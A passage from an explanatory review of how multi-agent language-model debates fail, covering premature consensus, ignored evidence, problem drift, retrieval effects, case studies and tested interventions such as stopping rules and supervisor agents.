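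Pitre and colleagues also measured whether one fault made another more likely later in the same debate. They used a ratio called lift:

lift = share of debates with the later fault after the earlier one / share with the later fault in comparable debates without the earlier one

| Earlier fault | Later fault | After the earlier fault | Without it | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | Tool result ignored | 11.6% | 4.2% | 2.79 |
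| Premature consensus | Correction ignored | 16.5% | 10.2% | 1.62 |
| Tool result ignored | Premature consensus | 70.7% | 51.6% | 1.37 |
| Correction ignored | Premature consensus | 60.4% | 49.5% | 1.22 |

The highest lift and the largest difference occur in different sequences of faults. Premature consensus was followed by about 7 more ignored tool results per 100 debates. An ignored tool result was followed by about 19 more cases of premature consensus per 100 debates. Because the association runs in both directions, a difficult question or a weak model could be causing both faults. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't establish a cause.

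The models' confidence was a poor guide to which debates had ended with wrong answers. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 10.5 points out of 100 in debates that ended with wrong answers and by 5.5 points in those that ended with right ones. Final confidence averaged 89 in the first group and 93 in the second, so the gap shrank from about 9 points to 4.

### What access to evidence changed

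Giving agents evidence made more difference than any other design choice Pitre and colleagues tested. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, failures fell from 74.6% to 36.4% when agents received supporting documents or search results. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 32.7 to 43.8 percentage points. In another set of runs, agents had different roles and only some could read the documents. The table shows the average accuracy of four teams in each setting.

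| What the agents could read | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 35.5% | 15.3% |
| Documents, for some agents | 72.3% | 40.5% |
| Documents or search results, for all agents | 76.3% | 51.0% |

Giving the documents to only some agents produced about 90% of the gain on HotpotQA and 70% on MuSiQue. The group usually accepted the answer of the agents with evidence, which is a strength of debate. But the study did not test one agent working alone with the same documents, so we can't tell whether debate added anything beyond the evidence itself.

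Retrieval also didn't help everywhere. On MedQA, teams that could search textbooks scored 64%, while teams that couldn't scored 65% with three agents and 63% with five. The teams with textbooks also had assigned roles, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

With retrieval, fewer debates had consensus faults overall, but those faults appeared in a larger share of the debates that still failed. An experimenter who counted faults only among failed debates might have wrongly concluded that the documents made agents agree too soon.

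### Discussions that drift

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied what happens when agents keep talking after they have agreed. Three copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each with a different expert role, discussed every task for seven turns. In 99% of cases they first agreed within two turns. They voted on a solution after each turn, and a program scored it from 0 to 1. If M(t) is the score after turn t, the change in that turn is

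focus(t) = M(t) − M(t−1)

Becker and colleagues say a debate has "problem drift" when its score falls below an earlier level. On a question with one right answer, this only means the group gave up the right answer. The measure doesn't show whether the agents strayed from the subject.

On all ten tasks, debates got worse more often than they improved. On MMLU-Pro, 8.7% of debates were worse after the seventh turn than after the first, and 4.0% were better. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the figures were 11.8% and 6.1%.

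The two studies measure change from different starting points, which may explain why these results appear to conflict with the gains Pitre and colleagues found. Pitre and colleagues compare the final answer with answers the agents gave independently, and their debates stop at agreement. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, the first turn already includes an exchange, so any correction in that exchange raises the starting score. Together, the studies suggest that the first exchange brings most of the gains and that further discussion after agreement tends to lose some of them. The studies also use different models and questions, so this explanation needs a direct test.

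On writing tasks, 75% to 89% of debates drifted at some point, but a lower score does not always mean an error. In one translation from German, the agents replaced "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending" with "To make such an assertion would be presumptuous and condescending". The score for overlap with the reference translation fell from 56.59 to 0, although both versions are reasonable.

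Eight people read excerpts from 170 debates classified as drifting. They found a lack of progress in 60, poor feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity in 43. Only 35, about a fifth, failed to stick to the task, which is what "drifting" ordinarily means. The readers found none of the listed faults in 29.

One debate about *Jane Eyre* shows the more common pattern. Asked how the housekeeper, Mrs Fairfax, differs from the narrator, all three agents correctly answered that she is more willing to take people at face value. On the next turn, one agent called this answer accurate but proposed "more reserved in her observations" as more precise. Another agreed, and the group adopted the wrong answer, even though neither agent had identified an error in the original.

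The *Jane Eyre* debate could be classified in several ways. Becker and colleagues put it under a lack of clarity, because the agents overanalysed the question. It would also fit what Pitre and colleagues call "answer drift", a change of answer without a clear reason. An earlier taxonomy, based on more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks, divides failures into poor system design, misalignment between agents and weak verification. The debate could belong to either of the last two groups. Percentages from different taxonomies are therefore hard to compare, even when the agents have made the same mistake.

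### Reading individual debates

Transcripts can also show that agents changed their texts without checking them. In a small independent attempt to repeat the biography experiment of Du and colleagues, two agents each wrote about a scientist, read the other's version, and then mostly copied it when revising. When two agents swap biographies, each takes on the other's errors, and none are removed from the debate.

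In the same experiment, different model versions graded the biographies very differently, mainly because they varied in how often they answered "uncertain" when asked whether a biography matched a known fact. One version of GPT-4 Turbo was the most lenient grader, but it became the most hesitant after the experimenter added a sentence explaining when to answer "uncertain". A change of grader between rounds could therefore look like a correction or a corruption.

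*MAD-Fact* (2025) gives a clear example of agents correcting another agent. Three agents judged the claim that the Pilgrims first landed at Plymouth, Massachusetts, in 1620. One accepted it. The other two objected that the Pilgrims had first anchored in Provincetown Harbor and founded Plymouth afterwards. The first agent then changed its verdict and repeated this distinction. The two agents had cited a specific fact and explained why the mistake was tempting, but the correction didn't change the group's answer, because two of the three agents were already right.

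In another case, the whole group changed from wrong to right. The claim was that the vaccines against chickenpox and against measles, mumps and rubella contain live but weakened viruses. All three agents had the facts about both vaccines right but rejected the claim because of its wording. One then withdrew its objection as pedantic, and the other two changed their answers only after reading its new one. The first agent had no dissenting answer to learn from, so it might have made the same correction alone.

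*L-MAD* includes a legal debate that reached the right answer without any correction. One co-owner of a property had paid its management costs, and another had since transferred their share to a third person. The question was whether the first co-owner could claim part of the costs from the new owner. A model working alone used only the article on sharing costs and answered no in all three attempts. In the debate, the first agent combined that article with one on successors and answered yes, and the other two agreed. The first agent gave this answer before any other agent had replied, so the improvement must have come from its role, its prompt or chance.

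### From a pattern in the logs to a change in the system

Debate logs can support opposite changes. *L-MAD* recommends stopping as soon as all agents agree. In one of its debates, the agents had to say whether someone who holds land as security for a loan must pay its management costs "unless the contract provides otherwise". All three correctly said yes, but they switched to no in the next round because the article they had been given did not contain that exception. Stopping when they first agreed would have preserved the right answer. Their objection was accurate, though, so the right answer must have depended on a rule they had not been given.

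*MAD-Fact* reports the opposite problem, in which debates that ended at the first consensus left no chance to correct wrong answers. Stopping early would also have made the wrong verdict on the vaccines final.

Whether to continue a debate after all agents agree depends partly on how often another round would correct wrong answers and how often it would replace right ones. In debates run by Pitre and colleagues, answers that all agents agreed on in round 0 were right 82% of the time. At that accuracy, another round raises accuracy only if agents correct wrong unanimous answers at more than 4.6 times the rate at which they abandon right ones. An experimenter can measure both rates on a sample of unanimous debates before choosing a stopping rule.

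Researchers have tested several other changes that logs suggest.

| Pattern in the logs | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents lack evidence for their claims | Agents can search for sources | In *MAD-Fact*, F1 on false claims rose from 0.57 to 0.73 on one benchmark and from 0.48 to 0.67 on another |
| The group keeps changing its answer | A supervisor model guides the debate | Pitre and colleagues found less switching but no fewer failures |
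| Weak agents adopt a bad answer to reach agreement | Agents vote at the end and need not agree | In *L-MAD*, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 64.5% to 68.5%, still below the 73.1% of a vote without debate |
| Agents replace a good answer with a worse one | The program repeats the turn | Becker and colleagues reduced the average loss over seven turns from 4.65 points to 2.59 |

In *MAD-Fact*, removing search lowered F1 on false claims by 0.16 and 0.19, while removing the debate lowered it by 0.09 and 0.06. The version without debate also used fewer model calls, which may explain part of its drop.

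Becker and colleagues tried adding an agent that told the others what was going wrong in their discussion. On MMLU-Pro, this reduced the number of drifting debates from 49 to about 40 out of 373, and repeating the turn reduced it to about 36. In this test, however, the program used the answer key to decide when to intervene, and Huang and colleagues found that such help greatly exaggerates the benefit of a model revising its answers alone.

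When a model had to detect the drift without the answer key, it caught 57% of cases, but only 15% of its warnings were correct. The added agent reduced the average loss for the weaker Qwen2 7B from 3.66 points to 0.08. Even so, stopping after the first of the seven turns would have been at least as accurate and used much less compute.

Pitre and colleagues trained a program that used only the agents' answers and stated confidence to predict three faults one round before they began. A debate counted as correctly classified if the program gave a warning before a fault, or gave none when no fault occurred. For premature consensus, the program was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% for a program that never gave a warning. For agents failing to recover after an agent had given no answer, the figures were 89% and 69%, but a rule that gave a warning whenever an agent gave no answer did about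 as well as the trained program.

The researchers suggest responding to such warnings by checking the evidence, settling the disagreement or asking the agents again, but they tested only the predictions. A warning of premature consensus may not be a good reason to interrupt a debate, because that fault was almost as common in the paired debates that ended with the right answer as in those that ended with a wrong one. To find out whether an interruption helps, an experimenter would have to continue copies of the same debate with and without it and compare the corrections and corruptions.
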